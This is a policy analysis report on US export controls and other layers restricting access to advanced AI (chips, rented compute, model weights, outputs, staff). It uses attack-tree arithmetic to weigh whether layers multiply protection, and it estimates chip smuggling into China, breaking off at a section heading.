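# Do layered controls on AI multiply protection, or does one open path defeat them?

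## What a layered control regime on AI is, and the two claims about it

A layered control regime on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of restrictions, at several separate points, on who can access advanced AI. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have the most powerful chips. The company that trained a model guards the model's files and decides which customers may query it. Each kind of restriction is a layer, and the adversary is the state, company or group it is meant to keep out. Most of the government restrictions described below are American, and their main target is China.

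In this report, "control" means deciding who gets a capability. In AI safety research, the word often means supervision, or watching an AI system so that it cannot do damage even if it tries to. A chatbot, for example, might have a filter that stops it from writing attack code for a customer and a monitor that looks for signs of it misbehaving on its own initiative. Only the filter is a control in the sense used here, because it restricts the customer's access to a capability.

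### What an adversary needs

An adversary that wants to build its own advanced model needs different things than one that is content to use a model somebody else built.

To build a model, a developer starts with a mathematical function that has billions of adjustable numbers. A computer runs examples (text, code, images, worked problems) through the function in batches and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The examples are the training data, and the final numbers are the model weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes weights as the "final mathematical parameters that encode an AI system's learned capabilities". The weights are stored as files, and anyone who gains access to the files can copy them.

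All that nudging takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which analysts often count in units of one Nvidia model, the H100. CSIS estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on roughly 25,000 chips of an older type than the H100. The total work in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and models of GPT-4's class took around 10²⁵ of them.

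AI also depends on know-how, the skill of the people who design the function, choose the data and keep thousands of chips working together for months. Better know-how can partly replace compute. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment piece from the London think tank Chatham House, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that released a highly competitive model despite limits on its hardware. Chatham House attributes this to smarter use of memory and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples).

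Someone who only wants to use a model needs either a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, or an account with a company that runs the model on its own machines. The account holder sends requests over the internet and gets back outputs, such as answers or programs, but never receives the weights. Developers can also use outputs to build models, by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. They don't have to own chips either, because they can rent time on a data centre's chips, which is called remote access.

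### The layers in December 2026

Chips have the most elaborate rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has been adding to them since October 2022. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced GPUs to about 45 countries, with some exemptions. It also needs one to ship them anywhere in the world to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. BIS can grant these licences, and since January 2026 it has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case, as its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of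 what goes to customers for use in the United States.

The rules on rented compute were unclear until 19 November 2026. Since then, a supplier has needed a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to those same Chinese and embargoed-country firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The state now places few controls on model weights, since the November rule removed their export classification. The developer's own security is therefore the main protection for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Open-weight models lack this protection because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are published.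 Chinese labs now publish strong open-weight models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that evaluators at the US standards institute NIST judged one of them, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older.

Companies restrict outputs, and since this summer the state has too. Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts that in April 2026 the American developer Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, plus the US government, test its strongest model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited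 to approved American institutions. The legal basis for this layer is unsettled, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised for years that remote access to software was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

Training data has almost no control layer of its own. None of the rules above is about it, and developers protect their private datasets mostly by not sharing them.

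The remaining layer covers people. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country (a "deemed export"), and the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States until a second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that a presidential memorandum from the same month says security agencies may help AI companies vet personnel.

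The layers target different adversaries, so a given adversary may face only one or two of the six. The chip rules cover particular countries and firms whose parent companies are based there. The June letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians. A company's customer checks apply to anyone it distrusts, at home or abroad. A criminal group in Ohio faces those checks and very little else on the list, while a lab in Beijing faces most of the layers.

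### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration made the fullest attempt to fit the layers into one scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). CSIS thought it might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". BIS published the rule on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS's stated concerns included AI models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks or serve mass surveillance.

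BIS described a "three-pronged strategy", and the chip quota was the prong that drew most of the attention. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, got a fixed allowance. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) puts this allowance at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined.

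TPP stands for total processing performance, the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. It is, roughly, the trillions of operations that a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allowance comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

The quota was measured in computing performance, so it would have covered fewer chips of each new generation. CSIS converts it to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. A government that committed to protecting the chips could get up to twice the quota. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. American companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

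According to CSIS, BIS could not police every data centre, so it rationed India's compute to leave less spare capacity that might end up in China.

A quota on chips does not stop a company from training a model in a permitted data centre and then sending the weights to Beijing. CSIS identifies this as the primary concern behind requiring authorised companies to notify the authorities when they train an advanced model. To address it, the rule required a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models and set the threshold for advanced training at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the training compute of GPT-4-class models. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls the licence requirement the first export control on model weights. BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign-owned customers wanted help training such a model.

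The remaining part was security. To deploy chips in bulk under a general authorisation, a company had to meet 19 requirements covering the transport and disposal of chips, record-keeping, staff vetting and the protection of model weights. The rules on weights were the strictest. For example, the company had to limit how fast data could leave the system, so that a thief could not copy a huge file quickly.

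The layers formed a single regime, rather than a set of separate rules, because good security around weights and staff was a condition for getting more chips. One path was left open deliberately. The rule did "not in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CSIS saw a perverse incentive in this, because a middle-tier country that resented the licences could turn to open models, to which China was the most prolific contributor.

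The rule was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by "downgrading" them to a second tier. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in that middle tier. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD warned the rule would push buyers towards China, that Microsoft's president told senators it had made 120 nations doubt American supply, and that the European Commission welcomed the reversal. Some American firms argued that the rule hurt business and also failed to address the security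 problem, while other AI companies supported it.

The formal rescission came only on 19 November 2026, in the same BIS rule that dealt with rented compute. BIS kept a few pieces, including its claim of worldwide jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nobody ever enforced the quotas or the weight control, so their history is evidence about politics but cannot settle whether the combined layers would have worked.

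### Multiplication and nullification

Chatham House argues for layered controls on AI because "any single point of control will be circumvented". It says smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the chip rules. To "govern through layers", it proposes thresholds on the compute available for training, limits on which queries people can run on a model and at what scale, and identity checks for people who access frontier systems through the cloud. It says that getting round all three at once is "significantly harder and more resource intensive than just one or two".

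Chatham House does not quantify "harder". The multiplication claim is that each added layer reduces the adversary's remaining chance of success proportionally, so a layer that stops half of all attempts cuts that chance in half. Chatham House says the layers work only if allied countries run them jointly, because adversaries look for gaps between national regimes.

The opposing argument starts from those gaps. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) before the November rule. They call rented cloud compute "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips, and they expect those buyers to switch channels when the rules change. If cloud access tightens, some will buy or smuggle hardware instead. If legal chips become plentiful, demand for the cloud may fall. And if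 countries define remote access differently, customers can go wherever the definition is loosest, in which case "restrictions aimed at one channel may not meaningfully reduce access, but instead redirect it".

Tang and Tran say "may", and they are writing only about compute. The nullification claim has no such hedge and applies to every layer. It is that an adversary will take any route that stays open, which makes all the other layers worthless. On this view, if a thief copies a model's weights, the government wasted whatever it spent on denying him the compute, data and know-how that went into training it, because he doesn't need them. BIS expresses a milder form of this worry when it says it designed the November rule so that its chip restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

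Chatham House describes an adversary who has to get past several restrictions "simultaneously", while Tang and Tran describe one who can choose among channels and needs only one. Either description can be right for a particular layer and adversary, depending on whether the layer is on the same route as the others or on a different one.

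## Barriers in sequence and alternative routes

An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut through the metal, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination branches further, because the thief can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the combination aloud.

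The tree has two kinds of junction. An attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, as with the four ways to open the safe, but needs all of the branches below an AND node, as with eavesdropping. Security researchers have extended this model in many ways (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, count more than 30 related methods), but the argument about layered controls needs little more than AND and OR.

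Working down through all the junctions gives a list of complete plans, each of which is a route. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk treat that list as the meaning of the tree, so two trees with different shapes are equivalent if they produce the same list. The burglar in their example has three plans, which are to steal the key, force the lock, or pick the lock, and then open the door.

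An attack graph shows each route as a path through a series of situations, which helps when the order of the steps matters. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing modelled an intruder on the internet who wants full control of a company's database machine. Each point in the graph is a situation, defined by which machines the intruder can use and with what privileges, and each arrow is an action that moves him to a new situation. On one path he takes over a neighbouring machine, plants a file that makes the database machine trust it, uses that trust to log in, and exploits a faulty program to become administrator.

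### The arithmetic of routes

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the rules for putting numbers on a tree. If the steps of a route succeed independently, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, then

chance of completing the route = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

An adversary who can choose among routes takes the best one:

adversary's best chance = the largest of the routes' chances.

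The cost of a route, by contrast, is the sum of its steps' costs, because the adversary has to pay for every step. An adversary who wants to save money takes the cheapest route. Time also adds up if the steps come one after another, but if the adversary can work on them in parallel, only the slowest step counts. The skill needed for a route is the skill needed for its hardest step, so adding barriers of equal difficulty does not increase it.

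In its case for layers, Chatham House uses the phrase "more resource intensive", which describes cost, and costs add rather than multiply. If each of three barriers costs an adversary $1 million to pass, a fourth like them raises the total from $3 million to $4 million. The extra million might stop a criminal gang, but a government willing to spend $3 million would probably spend $4 million. The claim that layers multiply protection is much stronger, because it means the fourth barrier cuts the adversary's chance of success by the same factor as the first.

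Suppose, then, that an adversary faces three barriers in a row and passes each with a chance of 0.1. His chance of passing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose there is also a short route, with a single barrier that he passes half the time. His best chance rises from 0.001 to 0.5. If the government responds by adding three more barriers of the same strength to the long route, his chance there falls to one in a million, but his best chance is still 0.5 because he can take the short route. If it instead strengthens the barrier on the short route so that he passes only one time in ten, his best chance drops to 0.1.

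It makes little difference if he has the resources to try both routes. With the original three barriers on the long route, and the short route at 0.5, the chance that at least one of the two attempts succeeds is

1 − (0.999 × 0.5) = 0.5005.

The example seems to support the nullification claim only in part, because the barriers on the long route are not worthless. If the government removed all three, the adversary would be certain to succeed. Keeping just one, which he has a 0.1 chance of passing, holds his best chance down to 0.5. The other two add no protection while the short route stays open. If the short route were then closed completely, his best chance would be 0.001 with all three barriers in place and 0.1 with only one.

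Schneier's safe shows the same switching in money. The cheapest way in that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because at that point the thief gives up on bribery and, presumably, hires some thugs to threaten him. The owner made bribery $60,000 more expensive and got $40,000 of protection for it. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

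Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, model a game in which the attacker chooses to attack at most one route. A single defender must hold several groups of targets, and a single attacker wins by taking any one group. In some groups the attacker must win every target, so such a group is equivalent to a route with several barriers. Both sides commit their forces at the same time, and whoever commits more to a target wins it. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the attacker never attacks more than one group and picks it at random so that the defender can't anticipate the choice.

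They also report a simpler experiment in which the attacker had to win only one of several targets. Attackers went for a single random target more than 80 percent of the time. This fell to almost 45 percent when luck mattered more in deciding who won each target. In theory, they should then have attacked every target, but they did so less than 30 percent of the time. Counting only the attacker's best route is therefore a decent approximation, at least for adversaries with limited resources. It is less accurate for a state that can steal weights, smuggle chips and rent compute all at once.

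### Retries

The figure of 0.001 is for a single attempt. An adversary who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The Irish Republican Army made the same point in 1984, after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher. Kovenock and Roberson quote its statement that the British government had to be lucky every time, while "We only have to be lucky once".

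Whether an adversary gets 1,000 attempts depends mostly on what a failure costs him. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1 percent risk of arrest, and an arrest ends the campaign. Then even if he would happily go on forever, his chance of succeeding before the police catch him is only about 9 percent:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

The attempts also have to be independent. A 0.001 chance of success could mean that any adversary gets through about once in a thousand tries. It could also mean that one adversary in a thousand can get through and the rest can't, however many times they try.

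Also, an adversary may not have to start again after each failure. If he has a 0.1 chance of passing each of three barriers and goes back to the start whenever he fails, he needs 1,000 attempts on average. If he keeps his progress, he needs an average of ten attempts at each barrier, or thirty in total. Each barrier still adds protection, but the protection no longer multiplies. A smuggler who has got his chips into a warehouse keeps them while he looks for a model to run on them. If a security team finds a hacker halfway into a company's network, he probably loses both his foothold and the use of the flaw that let him in. Layers that are physically and organisationally separate may therefore be the ones that an adversary can work through one at a time.

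### Cuts

Jha and colleagues analyzed a network in which an intruder can take four kinds of action, and found that three of them are essential to his attack. If the company makes any one of those three impossible, the database is safe. The fourth exploits a flaw in the remote-login service. If the company fixes that flaw, the intruder can still succeed, but not without setting off the alarm.

A cut is a set of barriers that includes at least one on every route. Jha and colleagues define the same thing from the intruder's side, calling a set of actions "critical" if he can't reach his goal without at least one of them. In their example, a single action forms a critical set. When there are several separate routes, a cut needs a different barrier for each.

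Cuts are useful because they limit the adversary even when the barriers are imperfect. Suppose he passes each barrier in a cut with a chance of at most 0.1. Whichever route he chooses contains one of those barriers, and he can't be more likely to pass the whole route than to pass that one barrier. His best chance is therefore at most 0.1. This does not depend on the barriers failing independently, whereas the figure of 0.001 for three in a row does. (An adversary who tries several routes can do better than 0.1, unless they all run through the same barrier and he gets only one go at it.)

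Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, has a household example. He objects to the popular saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, because a house can have locks on all its doors and windows and a burglar alarm as well. A burglar who breaks the worst lock still has the alarm to deal with. The locks are on alternative routes and the alarm is on all of them, so

burglar's best chance = chance against the worst lock × chance against the alarm.

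If a burglar beats the weakest lock half the time and the alarm one time in ten, his chance of beating both is 0.05. Hoepman is therefore right that the house is more secure than its weakest lock. The weakest-link saying still applies to the locks themselves, because a better one on the front door does nothing while the back door is easier to open. Hoepman's claim that properly designed systems are never built as chains also assumes that somebody designed the whole system. With AI, several governments and companies each put up their own barriers, and nobody has checked that every route past one barrier leads to a second.

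Finding the smallest cut can be difficult. Jha and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the graph grows. When they added two machines and four kinds of action to their example, the graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. As a practical alternative, they suggest blocking the action that appears on the most routes, crossing off those routes, and repeating until none is left. For AI, this is a reason to start with chips, provided that a barrier on chips does block the routes that pass through it.

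A step that several routes share can also help the adversary. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which the adversary must achieve two subgoals. One action, costing 2, achieves both, while the alternatives cost 3 for the first subgoal and 4 for the second. Adding the lowest cost of each subgoal gives 4, but the adversary needs to spend only 2 because the shared action has to be taken only once. Similarly, a country that smuggles in chips to train a model can use them afterwards to run it, so an estimate that counts the cost of the chips twice overstates the strength of the controls.

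### Hirshleifer and Varian on who pays for defence

Economists use "weakest link" for a different question. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a shared good people provide when each person decides how much to contribute. Economists had usually assumed that the total is the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer added a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and a best-shot rule, under which only the largest counts. He illustrated the weakest-link rule with a circular island whose residents each build part of the dyke, so the lowest stretch determines how well the island withstands a flood.

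People left to themselves tend to provide too little of a shared good. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and larger under the best-shot rule. This may be because an islander who skimps on his dyke floods himself along with everyone else, whereas when only the best effort counts, he might as well leave the work to a neighbour.

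Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the weakest-link and best-shot cases to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security, and the system gets less reliable as more parties join, since one of them is likely to find the effort especially expensive. In the best-shot case, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does any work, and the others free-ride.

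Hirshleifer and Varian explain why defenders put in the effort they do, while an attack tree takes the resulting barriers as given and shows how an adversary could get past them. The vocabulary can mislead when the two are combined. Countries that each police their own chip exports are in something like Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, because a smuggler can go through any of them, which makes them alternative routes. Barriers in sequence are closer to his best-shot case, since only one of them has to hold. Varian's results therefore support Chatham House's warning about gaps between national regimes. They also suggest a less obvious danger on a single route, where a chip regulator and an AI company could each put in less effort because they assume the other's barrier will be enough.

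### A tree for AI

Schneier advises drawing a separate tree for each goal, though the trees may share branches. For AI, it helps to separate three goals: running a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for a few users, serving one to millions of people, and training a rival model. The table lists the main routes to each goal. Each row is one route, and it is an AND node because every step in it must succeed. The rows for the same goal are alternatives.

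| Goal | Route | Steps the adversary must complete |
|---|---|---|
| Run a frontier model for a few users | Account with the developer | Pass the customer checks; get requests past the filters |
| | Stolen weights | Steal the weights; obtain some compute |
| | Published weights | Obtain some compute |
| Serve a frontier model to millions | Stolen weights | Steal the weights; obtain a lot of compute; find staff to run it |
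| | Published weights | Obtain a lot of compute; find staff to run it |
| Train a rival model | Own data | Obtain a lot of compute; gather data; find skilled researchers |
| | Another model's answers | Pass the customer checks; collect many answers; obtain a lot of compute; find skilled researchers |

Compute appears in six of the seven rows. The exception is the account, because the model then runs on the developer's own chips. In principle an adversary could also serve millions by reselling access through accounts, but the developer would have to overlook an enormous amount of traffic. A branch that leads to one goal can also lead to another. Someone who trains a rival model has his own weights, and can then run them for a few people or for millions if he has the compute.

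Each "obtain compute" in the table is itself an OR node. A Chinese company can buy American chips under a licence, smuggle them, buy chips made in China, or rent time in a foreign data centre. Refusing export licences puts a barrier on only the first of these branches, so a chip export rule is not necessarily a cut, even though chips are on most routes. To block the goal of serving millions by controlling compute alone, a government needs effective barriers on all four branches. The November 2026 rule on remote computing makes sense as an attempt to cover the rental branch.

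If the goal is to run a model for a few users, the compute barriers would have to be much tighter, since a small leak is enough. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let small orders through without a licence. Customer checks also have to cover the account route. Security around weights does not block the published-weights route, but whether that route counts depends on the exact goal. Published weights such as GLM-5.2's are enough for somebody who can accept a lag of about six months, but not for somebody who needs the latest model.

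Schneier stresses that the numbers in the same tree differ between adversaries. The criminal group in Ohio can buy chips in a shop, so it is almost certain to complete the compute step, and published weights give it an open route to anything those models can do. Tighter controls on chip exports would not change either of these facts.

### What each claim assumes

Layered controls can multiply protection only if they put barriers on the same route. Of Chatham House's three restrictions, an adversary who only wants to use a model through an account faces the identity checks and the query limits, but not the training threshold, because he isn't training anything. An adversary who wants to build a rival out of the model's answers has to get past all three. The claim that circumventing all three is much harder therefore applies to the second adversary but not the first. Someone who builds a rival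 from his own data, on his own chips, may face only the training threshold.

The barriers also have to fail independently. If the shell company that fools a chip exporter would fool a cloud provider just as well, the chance of passing both is nearer 0.1 than 0.01.

Retries also have to be difficult, and how difficult they are varies a lot between layers. An adversary who loses an account can open another under a new name, often within the day, while one who loses a shipment of chips has lost the money he paid for them and perhaps his supplier. The multiplied figure for a single attempt is therefore more informative about smuggling than about accounts, where an adversary may get hundreds of attempts.

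One open route defeats the other controls only if it supplies everything the goal requires. Stolen weights are only part of a route if the thief has no hardware to run them on. Whether a route is complete also depends on the goal, since a thief can get a working model from stolen weights while learning rather little about how to train the next one.

That route needs enough capacity too, and here the rule about taking the best route stops working. A single success is enough to get hold of one file, but serving millions of people takes a large amount of compute, which the adversary can combine from smugglers, foreign data centres and domestic factories. Suppose he needs the equivalent of 100,000 chips and the three sources supply 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. Together they fall 10,000 short. Closing one source removes only what it supplied, so a single leak doesn't make the other controls pointless,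 and closing it still leaves him the other sources.

A route can be open and still go unused, because the adversary has to know about it, have the resources to use it and think the goal is worth the expense. Schneier recommends that analysts pass their attack trees around for months because they will always miss some attacks, and attackers presumably miss some as well. A thief won't spend $200,000 to break into a safe with $100,000 in it. In a small model of Varian's, attacker and defender each decide how much effort to make. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what he has at stake, than it is for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away.

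Finally, the defenders must be unable to close the route in time, and how much time they have depends on the attacker's goal. A thief copying the weights needs the route only until the copy is complete, and closing it afterwards does not get the file back. Training a frontier model on rented chips takes months, so a government that notices halfway through can still stop the run by cutting off the rental. The customer may, however, keep the partly trained model and try to finish it elsewhere.

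## When a partial leak of chips matters

Chips can't be copied the way a file of model weights can, so whether an open route defeats the chip controls depends on how many chips come through it.

As early as 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted to keep the number of chips smuggled into China well below what a single lab needs, ideally at "tens or hundreds per year". It expected Chinese buyers to manage thousands or tens of thousands if they tried. The true number now seems to be far above both ranges.

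### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would account for about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice the arithmetic of an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method adds up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this sum for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales the result up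 to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market (between 20 and 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000).

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gives 700,000. Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

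Most of that width comes from the guess about how much smuggling is detected. If a tenth is detected, the true total is ten times the known total, but if four-fifths is detected, it is only a quarter larger. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Aqib Zakaria, who wrote ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* for a newsletter on Chinese technology, has also estimated smuggling. Epoch AI sets his figures beside its own and those of CNAS, all in H100-equivalents with 90 percent ranges:

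| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market method on CNAS's work.

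Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on guesses about detection. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest American smuggling case. Epoch AI says only that the mismatch is "consistent with" smuggling, since customs records can disagree for ordinary reasons.

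### The Super Micro case

That case accounts for half of the 282,000 on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a senior vice president of the American server maker Super Micro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the two employees allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers during 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million went on to China. The $510 million covers only April and May 2025, and Epoch AI interprets other passages of the indictment to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion ended up there.

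According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the indictment mentions an audit in August 2025 and accuses the men of staging dummy servers for inspectors, in Super Micro's own boxes, while the real ones were on their way to China. The indictment also alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Asking to see its data centre might have exposed the scheme sooner than counting boxes did. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the company, long before the public heard of the case.

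Super Micro itself faces no charges and says it is cooperating. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) reports that a Super Micro contractor was convicted in October.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, complains that investigators usually start work after the chips have gone. Late detection would be a damning flaw in security around model weights, where one successful theft is enough to defeat it, but with chips it still limits the damage. It stops the next shipment, though it doesn't bring back the servers already in China, and Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler once can reveal everything he moved before. Nvidia told AP that it refuses to service diverted machines, which presumably makes them less useful as they age.

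Operation Gatekeeper is a better-known but much smaller case. American prosecutors accused a network of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100s and H200s under an invented brand name. One defendant pleaded guilty. At $25,000 a chip, the price in two other cases on Epoch AI's list, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips, or about 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

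Closing a busy route also helps, though it's hard to say how much. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia later began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. But that figure covers only recorded trade from two countries, and smugglers can move to a third. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to order $170 million of servers for China through front companies in Thailand. Total smuggling therefore probably fell by less than 80 percent. BIS seems to expect such moves, because its November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as well as to Malaysia and Singapore. The rule exempts American-headquartered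 buyers (ChinaTalk, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*).

### Chips that China buys legally or makes itself

The Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that on the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. By late January, Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The House committee cites reports that these could exceed 400,000 chips, which is more than sixty times the number in the Gatekeeper case.

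The chips were slow to arrive, largely because of obstacles on the Chinese side. 80,000 Hours says Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. Around May, Nvidia still hadn't managed to ship H200s to China, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments "highly uncertain". An American licence therefore sets only an upper limit on shipments through this channel, and actual shipments can be far lower. This shortfall can't be credited to US controls, because it depends largely on Beijing's advice, which could change at any time.

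Banning a chip that was sold legally removes less compute than the legal sales supplied, because some of the demand evidently moves to the grey market. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to fit under the export limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Demand on the grey market seemed to drop when Washington relaxed the rule in July.

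Other chips still fall just below the limits. The House committee describes sales of two such data-centre chips, the L20 and L2, as relatively limited. 80,000 Hours says Chinese firms also bought more than a million of Nvidia's graphics cards this year for AI work. These cards are made for gaming and design, and each is worth much less than an H100. Nvidia also disables direct communication between them, which slows down training on many cards at once.

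Estimates of China's own production differ enormously, partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks China's main chipmaker could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI processors, it would produce tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) per year. But a finished AI chip also needs very fast memory, and the House committee cites an estimate that China's 2026 output of this memory is enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's leading chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. TrendForce forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market this year, which is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because Nvidia is mostly absent from that market.

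Huawei's output is also not all domestic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million dies for a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei, which had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. Anyone adding up the channels should not count these dies as evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency.

### The American lead in compute

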